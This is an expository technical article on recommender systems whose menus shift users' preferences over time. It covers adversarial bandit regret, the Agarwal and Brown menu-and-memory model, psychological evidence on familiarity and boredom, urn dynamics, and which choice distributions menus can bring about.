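# Recommender systems that shape user preferences over time: menus, memory and adversarial rewards

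## Background: recommendation, repeated choice and regret

A recommender system is software that selects which few items from a large collection to show a particular user. Video sites, online shops and music services depend on such systems. Most methods estimate a user's tastes from clicks and ratings, on the assumption that better estimates lead to better recommendations. A newer line of research starts from the observation that recommendations also change those tastes.

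Suppose a video site shows a viewer five clips, and the viewer picks one about restoring old motorcycles and watches it to the end. By the next day, the viewer knows a few new names and terms, and may be a little more likely to pick another motorcycle clip, or a little tired of motorcycles. The site chooses that day's five clips partly based on the previous day's pick. After a few hundred rounds, the record of picks reflects both what the viewer liked at the start and what the site happened to show, and the two are hard to separate.

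Many standard recommendation methods do not model how recommendations change users' tastes. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) give the example of matrix factorization, which fills the gaps in a table of users' ratings and assumes that each missing rating has one true, fixed value. A system can still be accurate despite this omission. They analysed a learning algorithm that assumes fixed tastes, serving users whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends, and under certain conditions it still learned what the population liked. However, the users' eventual tastes depended heavily on how much the algorithm experimented, and versions that stuck more closely to items that had already done well could polarize the users.

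### Shares of choice

In each round, the recommender shows the user a menu of k items from a stock of n, and the user picks exactly one. The item distribution is a list of n shares, summing to 1, that records how often the user chose each item over many rounds. If the stock holds only cooking, stunts and news, the list (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) describes a viewer who picked cooking 50% of the time, stunts 30% and news 20%. The same kind of list can also give the probability that the user picks each item in a single round.

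The set of all such lists is the simplex, which is a triangle when there are three items. Each corner stands for a viewer who always picks the same item, and the centre stands for equal shares.

A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. Recommenders produce convex combinations whenever they choose menus at random. Suppose that a menu of cooking and stunts gives the shares (0.6, 0.4, 0), and a menu of cooking and news gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). A site that tosses a fair coin to choose the menu gets the average, (0.55, 0.2, 0.25). On the triangle, this is the midpoint of the segment between the two original points. Any biased coin gives another point on that segment.

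### The bandit problem and regret

The mathematics of learning by repeated choice comes mostly from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payoffs. One running example in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is a news site that shows one headline in each round and gets a reward of 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. The site never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on another headline. Seeing only the reward of the chosen option is called bandit feedback. An investor who buys one stock each morning gets more feedback, because the evening's prices show how every other stock would have done. Under bandit feedback, the learner must sometimes choose options that look worse, to find out whether they are.

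The usual measure of performance in this setting is regret, which is the reward of the best fixed choice in hindsight minus the reward earned. The table below gives the rewards of three kinds of clip over four rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. For now, the site shows one clip at a time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
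| Stunts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| News | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Suppose the site plays news, then stunts twice, then cooking. It earns 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best fixed choice was cooking in every round, which would have earned 1.8, so the regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round. This benchmark is modest, since a site with perfect foresight would have earned 3.0 by playing stunts twice and then news twice, and its regret would have been negative. Under bandit feedback, the site sees only four of the twelve entries in the table, so it cannot calculate its own regret. Analysts use regret instead, by proving limits on it in advance.

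The comparison need not be with single items. An item distribution x also earns a definite amount, namely the average of the item totals weighted by the shares in x. Half cooking with a quarter each of stunts and news would have earned 1.725. For a chosen set S of distributions, the benchmark set, the general definition is

Regret = (the largest value, over all x in S, of Σ rₜ · x) − Σ rₜ(iₜ)

Here rₜ is the list of rewards in round t, rₜ · x is the average reward under the shares x, iₜ is the item picked, and both sums run over all T rounds. Since the picks involve chance, theorems usually bound the expected value of this quantity. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so when S is the whole simplex, the best x is always a corner, which puts the entire share on a single item. When S excludes the corners, the benchmark can be lower.

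Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. Researchers often call a learner with this property "no-regret", as in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Despite the name, total regret may keep growing forever. The guarantee is also relative to a benchmark set of distributions, so if every distribution in that set earns little reward, a no-regret recommender may earn little too.

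### Rewards that follow no law

In the table, stunts earn high rewards for two rounds and then earn none. The simplest bandit models rule this out by assuming that each item's rewards come from one fixed probability distribution. That assumption is doubtful for a platform that depends on advertising.

In March 2017, Johnson & Johnson, PepsiCo, McDonald's and other large brands pulled their advertisements from YouTube because the ads were appearing next to offensive videos, some posted by groups affiliated with terrorists. *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* (Ingram, 2017) reported that analysts at Nomura Instinet expected YouTube to lose up to 7.5% of its revenue for the year, while analysts at RBC expected little effect.

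Rule changes can also alter the platform's reward for a clip, even if a viewer enjoys it just as much as before. According to YouTube's public log of its advertising rules, a clip with strong swearing in the first seven seconds might receive no ad revenue under the rules of November 2022. In March 2023 it could earn a limited amount, and in July 2025 it became eligible for ad revenue. The log also records that in March 2022 YouTube made content that exploits or condones the war in Ukraine ineligible until further notice.

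The theory models rewards as adversarial, meaning that they may change from round to round in any way, with no probability law assumed. Many papers, including *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), use losses instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed. "Adversary" is the conventional name for whatever fills in the table of rewards, and it implies no ill will. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) equates the adversary with Nature. The adversarial assumption allows a strong guarantee, because a bound that holds for the worst possible table also holds for the one that advertisers, regulators and news events produce. When rewards do come from fixed distributions, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, but an algorithm built for the worst case may give up some of that advantage.

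Worst-case tables are also the reason these algorithms make random choices. An adversary can predict a deterministic algorithm's next choice and assign a loss of 1 to that item and 0 to the others. With three items and 300 rounds, the algorithm loses 300. The three items' losses also add up to 300, so at least one item has a total loss of 100 or less, and the regret is at least 200. Slivkins notes that the same argument works for any number of items.

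An algorithm can defeat this trick by choosing at random. EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, gives each item a probability of being chosen and raises it for items that have done well. To make up for the missing feedback on the other items, it divides each observed result by the probability of the choice that produced it. Rarely chosen items therefore count for more when they are chosen, which makes the estimates right on average. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) quotes a regret bound for EXP3 that amounts to √(7·T·n·ln n) for n items over T rounds. For three items this is about 4.8 times √T. The regret is then at most about 480 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.048 per round, and at most about 4,800 over a million rounds, or 0.0048 per round. Over the four rounds of the table the bound is 9.6, which is more than the site could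 possibly lose, so guarantees of this type are informative only over long runs.

### From one item to a menu

Agarwal and Brown (2022) introduced the central model of this subject in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, published at NeurIPS. The model adds a menu and a user with a memory to the adversarial bandit. They were worried about the "rabbit hole", where the further a viewer goes into one kind of content, the more likely the viewer is to continue. They list harms to users and to society, such as echo chambers and rapid political polarization. They also list a harm to the platform, since advertisers may decide to pay less for rabbit-hole content after the viewer's habits have formed around it.

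Researchers disagree about how often real recommenders lead people down such holes. Agarwal and Brown cite work by Derek O'Callaghan and colleagues, who found that people watching extreme political videos were likely to end up in an ideological bubble within a few clicks. The literature review in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) also covers later studies with contrary findings, including a 2019 study by Ledwich and Zaitsev, which found that YouTube's algorithm tended to favour mainstream material over fringe material. The model assumes feedback between picks and preferences and shows what a recommender could then achieve, so it does not settle this dispute.

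Besides the recommender, the model has an adversary and a user, who are separate parties. The adversary sets the rewards. The user picks from the menu at random, with probabilities that depend on the user's past picks through a rule the recommender does not know at the start. The user has no stake in the platform's rewards and is not trying to lower them.

One could instead treat the user as part of the adversary and let the rewards react to what the site has shown. Arora and colleagues explain why ordinary regret is then a poor measure. If an opening clip puts a viewer off so badly that every later clip earns nothing, ordinary regret for those later rounds is zero, because no other clip would have earned more in any of them. The site therefore gets a perfect score for those rounds despite having lost nearly everything. Arora and colleagues propose a stricter measure, policy regret, which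 compares the site's earnings with what it would have earned had it followed the alternative from the first round. They also prove that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adversary that reacts to the whole past. Agarwal and Brown avoid this difficulty by fixing the sequence of rewards at the outset, so that the rewards do not respond to the picks and only the user's behaviour depends on history.

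The recommender's control over what the user chooses depends on the menu size, k. When k = 1, the user must choose the only item shown, so preferences don't affect the choice and the problem becomes the ordinary adversarial bandit problem (Agarwal and Brown, 2024, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*).

When a menu has two or more items, the recommender can only influence the pick. Suppose a viewer always likes all clips equally. A clip that appears in every menu of five gets one pick in five on average. If that clip earns 1 in every round and all the others earn 0, the site can expect at most T/5, while the best single item would have earned T. The expected regret against that item is therefore at least 0.8T, which is linear in T, and learning cannot bring it below that. A fair benchmark has to contain distributions that menus can bring about. In the table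 above, with menus of two and a viewer who likes everything equally, no item can take more than half the picks on average. The best attainable mixture is half cooking and half stunts, worth 1.75 instead of 1.8, and picks that earned 1.5 would have a regret of 0.25 against it.

The 2024 paper, presented at the learning-theory conference ALT, extends the model to users whose older choices influence their preferences less over time. Later that year, *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* treats the problem as a special case of a wider class, in which a controller steers a system whose state responds to the controller's actions.

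### Whose reward

Throughout, the reward is what the platform gains, such as advertising revenue, watch time or purchases. Sublinear regret means that the platform earns nearly as much reward per round as the best distribution in the benchmark set, whether or not the user is better off.

Even when the reward is the user's enjoyment, low regret does not show that a recommender has served the user well. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies a model in which the recommender shows one item per round, the reward is the user's liking for that item, and the user's tastes move towards items they like. Maximizing this reward is almost trivial. The recommender finds any item the user initially likes, even slightly, and shows it forever. Regret then stays below a fixed number however long the process runs, because the user's taste converges on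 the item. The user ends up liking the item very much, but the recommender has learned little more than that the user did not dislike it at the start. A regret bound does not measure whether such a change violates the user's autonomy. The paper also studies how to recommend items while leaving the user's preferences roughly unchanged.

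## How past choices change the next one

In the menu-and-memory model, a user's history influences the next pick only through the memory vector, which lists each of the n items' share of the user's past. The preference model turns those shares into scores, which set the odds of the next pick.

### One round

A round in the model of Agarwal and Brown has five steps.

1. The recommender shows the user a menu.
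2. The preference model assigns each item i a score fᵢ(v) between 0 and 1, which depends on the user's current memory vector v.
3. The user picks item i from the menu with probability fᵢ(v) / Σ fⱼ(v), where the sum runs over the items j in the menu.
4. The pick enters the user's memory, which changes v.
5. The recommender sees which item the user picked and collects that item's reward for the round.

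A viewer who has made 100 picks, 50 of cooking, 30 of stunts and 20 of news, has v = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If each item's score is 0.05 plus 0.95 times its share, the scores are 0.525, 0.335 and 0.24. When the site offers only cooking and news, the viewer picks cooking with probability 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.24), or about 69%, and news with probability 31%. The score for stunts doesn't affect these probabilities, because stunts are not in the menu. Doubling all the scores wouldn't change them either, because only the ratios between scores matter.

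Items that the viewer sees but doesn't pick have no effect on the memory vector. The recommender can therefore keep an exact copy of the vector if it knows how memory weights past picks, and Agarwal and Brown assume in their 2024 paper that it does. It still has to learn the preference model.

### Two kinds of memory

Agarwal and Brown's first paper gives every past pick the same weight. If the user has made m picks and then picks item i, the memory vector becomes

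(m · v + eᵢ) / (m + 1)

where eᵢ is the list with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. The 2024 paper adds a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of every old pick in each new round. After t rounds, the share of item i in memory is

vₜ₊₁(i) = (Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ over the rounds s in which the user picked i) / (Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ over all rounds s from 1 to t)

Setting γ = 1 gives all past picks equal weight. With a smaller γ and a long history, each new pick changes the memory vector from v to approximately γ · v + (1 − γ) · eᵢ. The memory horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of recent picks that dominate memory. For γ = 0.95, the horizon is 20.

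The two rules respond to new picks at very different speeds. If a viewer with 1,000 past picks makes 60 more, the first 1,000 still hold 1,000/1,060 of the weight, or 94%, under equal weights, but only about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%, with γ = 0.95. In the cooking and news example, if the viewer picks news and the site offers the same menu again, the chance that they pick news rises from 31.4% to 32.2% under equal weights, and to 35.7% with γ = 0.95.

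Under equal weights, each new pick changes the user's memory less than the one before. The tenth pick makes up a tenth of memory when the user makes it, and the ten-thousandth makes up one ten-thousandth. The effects of the early rounds, whether by design or by luck, are therefore hard to undo later.

Human memory probably follows neither rule exactly. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) models repeated listening on the music service Deezer with a formula from ACT-R, a long-established theory of human cognition. In this version, the weight of a past listen falls with the square root of its age, so a listen four times as old counts half as much. Recent listens fade quickly, but old ones last much longer than they would with any fixed γ below 1.

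### What shape a preference can take

The model puts few restrictions on how scores depend on memory. In the simplest case, an item's score depends only on its own share, v. A score that rises with v, such as 0.05 + 0.95v, describes a user who likes what is familiar, while a score that falls, such as 1 − 0.95v, describes a user who tires of it. Agarwal and Brown allow any polynomial of limited degree that keeps the scores in range, so a score can also rise and then fall.

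An item's score can depend on several shares at once. For example, the score for baking clips might rise with the user's share of cooking clips and fall with their share of stunts. In this model, a rabbit hole is a group of items that raise one another's scores and lower the scores of all other items.

Agarwal and Brown also consider scores made of a few sine waves, meant for users who go through phases of liking something. These scores vary with the item's share of the user's memory rather than with time. Such a user loses interest because the item has come to fill more of their memory.

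Two conditions keep these functions manageable. The first is the score floor, λ, the lowest score any item can have at any memory vector. Since no score exceeds 1, a user facing a menu of k items picks each of them with probability at least λ/(λ + k − 1). With λ = 0.05, this minimum is 1 in 21 for a menu of two and 1 in 81 for a menu of five. If an item's score could reach zero, the user would never pick it while the score stayed there, and the recommender could only leave it in the menu and wait for other picks to raise its score. In the 2024 paper, Agarwal and Brown interpret λ as the user's willingness to explore.

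The other condition is smoothness, which limits how fast scores can change. A preference model is smooth with constant L if, for any two memory vectors v and w and every item i,

|fᵢ(v) − fᵢ(w)| ≤ L · Σⱼ |vⱼ − wⱼ|

After m picks, one more pick moves the memory vector by at most 2/(m + 1) in this measure under equal weights, and by at most about 2(1 − γ) under discounting. With L = 1, one more pick after 1,000 can therefore change a score by at most about 0.002 under equal weights, but by up to 0.1 with γ = 0.95. A recommender's estimate of the scores thus stays roughly right for a while, and for much longer if the user forgets slowly. A user who abandons a topic once it passes 10% of their viewing would violate the condition, because the score would jump.

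### Evidence on familiarity and boredom

Some of the 2024 results require scores that generally rise with familiarity. Agarwal and Brown describe this assumption as widespread and cite *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed experiments relevant to recommendation.

The main support for the idea that past choices change later ones is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, participants repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised a shape's attractiveness rating by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Much of the other research on the effect uses material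 that means nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them. This controls for earlier exposure, but the material is very different from what people see on a video site.

The same review also covers experiments in which enjoyment fell. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it after three days, on a 100-point scale. Listeners' enjoyment of a song dropped by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Curmei and colleagues did not test their models of these effects on data from a working recommender. They simulated users who turn towards content that was better than expected and away from content that was worse. These users' tastes swung back and forth, a pattern the researchers had not found in the psychological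 literature.

Part of the conflict may come from when researchers collect ratings. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) notes that participants in mere-exposure experiments typically see the material first and rate it afterwards, while those in studies of aesthetic fatigue make one judgement after another. A user who keeps choosing the next clip is arguably closer to the participants in the fatigue studies. The number of repetitions also matters. According to *Headlines win elections* (2023), a study of how media exposure affects voting, the mere-exposure effect is reliable at around 10 presentations but can reverse for some kinds of material, especially at 30 or more.

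Sguerra and colleagues found that users' interest in a song can rise or fall with repeated plays. They followed about 52,000 Deezer users and 13,700 songs released in August 2022, so that few listeners would already know the music, and counted a play as a listen if the user heard more than 80% of the song. They grouped user-song pairs by total number of plays. In every group, about 62% of first plays were listens. With repetition, the share of plays that were listens rose, peaked and then fell among pairs with 17 to 50 plays, but only fell among those with 5 to 16. Part of this difference comes from the grouping itself, because users who lose interest in a song early end up in the group with fewer plays. In the researchers' earlier work on classic rock, which listeners were more likely to know already, the chance of a listen fell from the start.

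A randomized experiment suggests that the direction of the effect also varies between people. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked paid online participants to read and rate 50 comics from five series. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and another of 38 saw them in blocks, with all ten comics from one series before the next. Both groups read the same comics, so with fixed preferences their average ratings should have matched. Instead, ratings for three of the five series were reliably higher in rotation, by up to 0.57 points on a 9-point scale. People who read comics less than daily gave every series higher ratings in rotation, by up to 1.5 points, while daily readers gave higher ratings in blocks, by up to 0.7. These subgroups had only 16 to 23 members each. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the block order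 put one series entirely at the end of a session of up to half an hour. The model can accommodate such differences, since each user has their own preference model, but a recommender cannot assume that repetition will please a particular user.

These experiments mostly vary what people see, but the model's memory records only what they pick. Whether choosing itself changes preferences is a separate, older dispute. People rate an item higher after choosing it, but their ratings can appear to shift simply because the choice reveals which item they already preferred. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies with designs that remove this artefact and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations across 2,191 participants. One proposed explanation is that people infer what they like from what they remember choosing. *How decisions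 and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) recounts an experiment in which participants chose a favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched the jars, and the participants justified a choice they had not made.

The contrary evidence comes from economics. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large preregistered experiment with real payments. Participants first chose between a target lottery and an alternative randomly assigned to be clearly better or clearly worse. The assignment almost entirely determined this choice, so it revealed nothing about taste. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, with neither obviously better. They picked the target about equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it. This is good evidence against an effect of choosing alone, at least for lotteries.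 It is weaker evidence about video, where people also watch what they pick and know less exactly what they are getting.

Preferences can shift within a single session. In a snack-choice experiment, *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) compared 1,726 pairs of trials in which participants chose between the same two snacks. The further apart the two trials were, the less often participants made the same choice. This pattern alone does not show that the choices in between caused the change.

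The evidence supports the model's premise that preferences respond to history, but not a general rule that scores rise with familiarity. The experiments also measure the effect of repetitions, whereas a score in the model depends on each item's share of past picks. Thirty plays are most of a history of 40 picks but almost none of a history of 10,000. One item's share can also rise only if others fall. If scores rise with shares, a viewer who starts watching news therefore becomes less keen on cooking, although nothing about cooking has changed. Sguerra and colleagues object to a similar feature in one of Curmei and colleagues' models, pointing out that a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

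### Two clips, shown forever

Even a mild preference for familiar items can have lasting effects when the menu never changes. The calculations in this section use only the model and no data on real users.

The site shows the same two clips, A and B, in every round, and the viewer weights all picks equally. Let x be A's share of the m picks so far, and p(x) the chance that the viewer picks A next. The expected change in x from the next pick is

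(p(x) − x) / (m + 1)

A's share therefore tends to rise when the chance of picking A, p(x), is greater than its current share, x, and to fall when it is smaller. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, analyses such processes as a drift, here p(x) − x, plus random noise, with steps that shrink in proportion to 1/m. If the drift is a continuous function of x, the share always settles at a value where the drift is zero. Under this fixed menu, the share would eventually settle even for a viewer whose score for a clip is a wave.

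With the score λ + (1 − λ)v, the two scores always add up to 1 + λ, and the drift works out as

p(x) − x = −(2λ / (1 + λ)) · (x − ½)

The drift always points towards one half, so the shares of A and B eventually become equal, but very slowly. At λ = 0.05 the coefficient is about 0.095, and the expected imbalance shrinks roughly as m to the power −0.095. About 64.5% of an imbalance present at round 100 remains at round 10,000. A viewer who picked A in 70 of the first 100 rounds will, on average, have picked it in about 63% of the first 10,000. The expected imbalance doesn't fall to half its round 100 level until around round 145,000.

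Probability theorists call this process a Friedman urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, then returns it along with extra balls of the same colour and a smaller number of the other. The viewer with λ = 0.05 corresponds to an urn that gains 20 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that many people find it counterintuitive that the colours even out, even if the urn gains 1,000 balls of the drawn colour for each one of the other. He also reports a theorem by David Freedman, which implies that early fluctuations outweigh all the later noise whenever λ is below one third, as it is for this viewer.

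At λ = 0 the drift disappears, because the chance of picking A equals A's share. This is the Pólya urn, in which every drawn ball goes back with one more of its own colour. A's share still settles, but at a random value. If the viewer starts with one pick of each clip, A's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Pemantle notes that economists who rediscovered this behaviour named it "lock-in".

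A stronger liking for the familiar changes the outcome. With the score λ + (1 − λ)v², the drift is zero at one half and also wherever

x(1 − x) = λ / (1 − λ)

Since x(1 − x) is at most ¼, this equation has solutions other than one half only when λ is below 0.2. At λ = 0.05, these solutions are about 94% and 6%. The table gives the chance that the viewer picks A next under each rule for this λ.

| A's share so far | Score 0.05 + 0.95v | Score 0.05 + 0.95v² |
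|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 59% | 66% |
| 70% | 68% | 79% |
| 80% | 77% | 88% |
| 90% | 86% | 93% |
| 98% | 93% | 95% |

In the middle column, the chance of picking A is always a little closer to one half than A's share is. In the right-hand column, a viewer at 60% picks A 66% of the time, so the lead grows until the share reaches about 94%, where the score floor stops it. Here one half is unstable because any small lead tends to grow, even though the drift at one half itself is zero. The theorems that Pemantle surveys imply that the share settles at one half with probability zero. It ends at about 94% or 6%, each with positive probability. Without random variation, a viewer who picked A in 55 of the first 100 rounds would reach 70% at about round 1,100 and 90% at about round 20,000. In practice, luck could still reverse such a small early lead.

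Forgetting weakens the effect of past picks on the next one. With γ = 0.95, a viewer whose memory is 94% A would need only 13 consecutive picks of B to bring A below half. Under equal weights, a viewer with the same share after 1,000 picks would need almost 900. Forgetting also makes an expected imbalance shrink faster under the first rule, λ + (1 − λ)v, halving it in about 145 rounds. But each new pick takes up 5% of memory, so the shares never settle, and the viewer drifts through long stretches dominated by one clip or the other.

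Boredom reduces an imbalance in past picks much faster than forgetting does. If an option's score falls as its share of past picks rises, as in 1 − 0.95v, and all picks count equally, only about 27% of an imbalance at round 100 remains at round 200. A fixed menu can therefore entrench a habit or dissolve it, depending on the shape of the preference model. The experiments suggest that this shape differs between people and between the tenth repetition and the fortieth.

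In all of these cases, the site shows both clips every time, ignores its rewards and learns nothing about the viewer, so it isn't set up to steer anyone. Under the squared rule, two viewers with the same preference model and the same menus can still end up at opposite extremes because of a few chance picks in the first rounds. Someone who looked only at their later records would conclude that one had always loved A and the other B.

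## What a menu can make a user choose in one round

A site that varies its menus has more influence than one that always shows the same two clips, but the user's current scores limit that influence in any single round. Suppose a viewer currently scores cooking at 0.8, stunts at 0.4 and news at 0.2, and the site shows two of the three. Only three menus are possible, and each fixes the chances of the next pick.

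| Menu | Cooking | Stunts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and stunts | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Cooking and news | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Stunts and news | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

By choosing the menu at random, the site can produce any convex combination of these three rows, but no other distribution. Agarwal and Brown call the set of all such combinations the instantaneously realizable distributions, or the IRD set. In general, if p(K, v) is the list of pick probabilities when a user with memory v sees menu K, then IRD(v) is the set of all convex combinations (the convex hull) of the lists p(K, v) for all menus of k items. In this example, the IRD set is a filled triangle inside the triangle of all item distributions, with the three rows as its corners.

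The site cannot make this viewer pick all three kinds of clip equally often. News reaches one third of the picks only if the site shows stunts and news every time, and then the viewer never picks cooking. This is easy to see from the table with three items, but a site with 100 items and menus of five has 75,287,520 possible menus, so it needs a quicker test.

### Menu time

In their 2024 paper, Agarwal and Brown reduce the test to one number per item. Let x be the target distribution and fᵢ the current score of item i. The menu time of item i is

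μᵢ = k · (xᵢ / fᵢ) / Σⱼ (xⱼ / fⱼ)

where the sum runs over all n items. An item needs more menu time if its target share is larger or its score is lower. The menu times always add up to k, the number of places in the menu. The target is in the IRD set exactly when no item's menu time exceeds 1.

To see why a reachable target must pass this test, suppose that the site shows each menu K with probability p_K and that the picks follow x. Write S_K for the sum of the scores in menu K. The user picks item i from that menu with probability fᵢ / S_K, so

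xᵢ = fᵢ · Σ (p_K / S_K)

where the sum runs over the menus that contain i. Call p_K / S_K the weight of menu K. The equation then says that xᵢ / fᵢ is the total weight of the menus containing i. Adding this up over all items counts every menu k times, once for each item in it, so Σⱼ (xⱼ / fⱼ) is k times the weight of all menus together. The menu time μᵢ is therefore the fraction of the total weight that belongs to menus containing i, and a fraction of a total cannot exceed 1.

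For the converse, suppose that every menu time is at most 1. The procedure in the next subsection then finds menu weights w_K that add up to 1, such that the menus containing item i have total weight μᵢ. The site shows menu K with probability proportional to w_K · S_K. The user picks item i from a menu K that contains it with probability fᵢ / S_K, which cancels the factor S_K, so the overall chance of picking i is proportional to fᵢ · μᵢ. By the definition of menu time, this is proportional to xᵢ. The overall chances and the shares xᵢ both add up to 1, so they are equal.

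For the viewer with scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, equal shares would require menu times of 0.29, 0.57 and 1.14. This target is unreachable because news would have to be in the menu more than 100% of the time. For a target of 40% cooking, 35% stunts and 25% news, dividing each share by its score gives 0.5, 0.875 and 1.25, which add up to 2.625. The menu times are then 0.381, 0.667 and 0.952. All are below 1, so this target is reachable.

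### Building the random menu

The MenuDist procedure finds the menus by filling a schedule of length 1 that has k places at every moment. It always includes the items with the most menu time left. If several items tie for the last places, they share those places equally. A stage ends when another item joins the tie.

In the example, the menu times are 8/21 for cooking, 14/21 for stunts and 20/21 for news. All values in the table are in units of 1/21.

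| Stage | Length | Menus in the schedule | Time left for cooking, stunts, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8, 14, 20 |
| 1 | 6 | Stunts and news | 8, 8, 14 |
| 2 | 12 | News with cooking for half the stage, news with stunts for the other half | 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3 | All three menus, for equal lengths | 0, 0, 0 |

Stunts and news together take up 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 units, cooking and news take up 7, and cooking and stunts take up 1. Multiplying these by the sums of the scores in each menu (0.6, 1.0 and 1.2) gives 7.8, 7.0 and 1.2, which add up to 16. The site therefore shows stunts and news with probability 0.4875, cooking and news with probability 0.4375, and cooking and stunts with probability 0.075. The resulting shares are

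- cooking: 0.075 × 0.8/1.2 + 0.4375 × 0.8/1.0 = 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40
- stunts: 0.075 × 0.4/1.2 + 0.4875 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.025 + 0.325 = 0.35
- news: 0.4375 × 0.2/1.0 + 0.4875 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.0875 + 0.1625 = 0.25

News appears in the menu in 92.5% of rounds and gets a quarter of the picks, while cooking appears in about 51% and gets 40%. The percentages of rounds differ from the menu times of 0.952 and 0.381 because menu time also depends on how strong the competing items in each menu are.

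The schedule could fail only if some item had more menu time left than the schedule. An item guaranteed a place on the menu uses up its time as fast as the schedule runs, so it cannot end up with more time left than the schedule. The items tied for the last places cannot either, because at least k items have at least as much time left as they do, and the times left for all items add up to k times the schedule's remaining length.

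At least one item joins the tie at each stage, so there are at most as many stages as items, and each stage needs at most as many menus as there are tied items. For 100 items, the total is at most 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 menus. In their first paper, Agarwal and Brown instead solved a system of linear equations and inequalities with one unknown for every possible menu, or about 75 million for menus of five. Both methods need the user's current scores, which in practice the site has to estimate.

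### Shares within reach at every memory

Each pick changes the user's memory and therefore the scores, so a target that is reachable in one round may not be reachable later. Agarwal and Brown define a smaller set, the everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions (EIRD), which contains only the distributions that are in the IRD set at every possible memory vector. A site can produce any of these distributions in every round, whatever the user has picked before. Agarwal and Brown use the EIRD set as the benchmark for regret, and they prove that some more ambitious benchmarks are unattainable.

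If the user always likes all items equally, the IRD set is the same at every memory, and the EIRD set consists of all distributions in which no item gets more than 1/k of the picks. Most preference models give a smaller EIRD set, because each distribution in it has to be achievable at every memory, including those the user may never have.

The EIRD set can be empty. Suppose a viewer scores each kind of clip at 0.05 plus 0.95 times its share of memory, and each menu offers two of cooking, stunts and news. If the viewer's memory is half cooking and half stunts, both of those score 0.525 and news scores 0.05. News then gets at most 0.05/0.575, or 8.7%, of the picks, even if it is in every menu. By symmetry, other memories limit stunts and cooking to 8.7% each. A distribution in the EIRD set would have to satisfy all three limits, so its shares would add up to at most 26% instead of 100%. For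 this kind of rule, the set is non-empty only if the score floor λ, which is 0.05 here, is at least one third.

A high enough floor guarantees that the set is not empty, whatever the preference model. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* rearranges the menu-time test into one inequality per item:

(k − 1) · xᵢ / fᵢ ≤ Σ xⱼ / fⱼ, summed over the items j other than i

Since all scores lie between λ and 1, the left side is at most (k − 1) · xᵢ / λ and the right side is at least 1 − xᵢ. The inequality therefore holds at every memory if

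xᵢ ≤ λ / (λ + k − 1)

The EIRD set thus contains every distribution in which no item's share exceeds this cap, which equals the smallest possible chance that a user picks a given item from a menu. The set contains only these distributions in the least favourable models, where each item scores λ at some memory while all the others score 1.

The main drawback of this benchmark concerns items that users dislike. An item that scores 0.05 at every memory while the others score 1 gets at most 1 pick in 81 from menus of five, whatever the menus. But the EIRD set also rules out large shares for an item that the user dislikes only at first and would come to love, because the memories at which its score is low still count. If only such an item earns money, the benchmark earns very little.

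### Three score floors

The papers assume different score floors. For 100 items and menus of five, the formula for the cap shows how much each floor guarantees.

| Score floor | Value | Largest share guaranteed to be reachable | Smallest number of items that can share all picks equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| (k − 1)/(n − 1) | 0.040 | 1.0% | 100 |
| k/n | 0.05 | 1.2% | 81 |
| k²/n | 0.25 | 5.9% | 17 |

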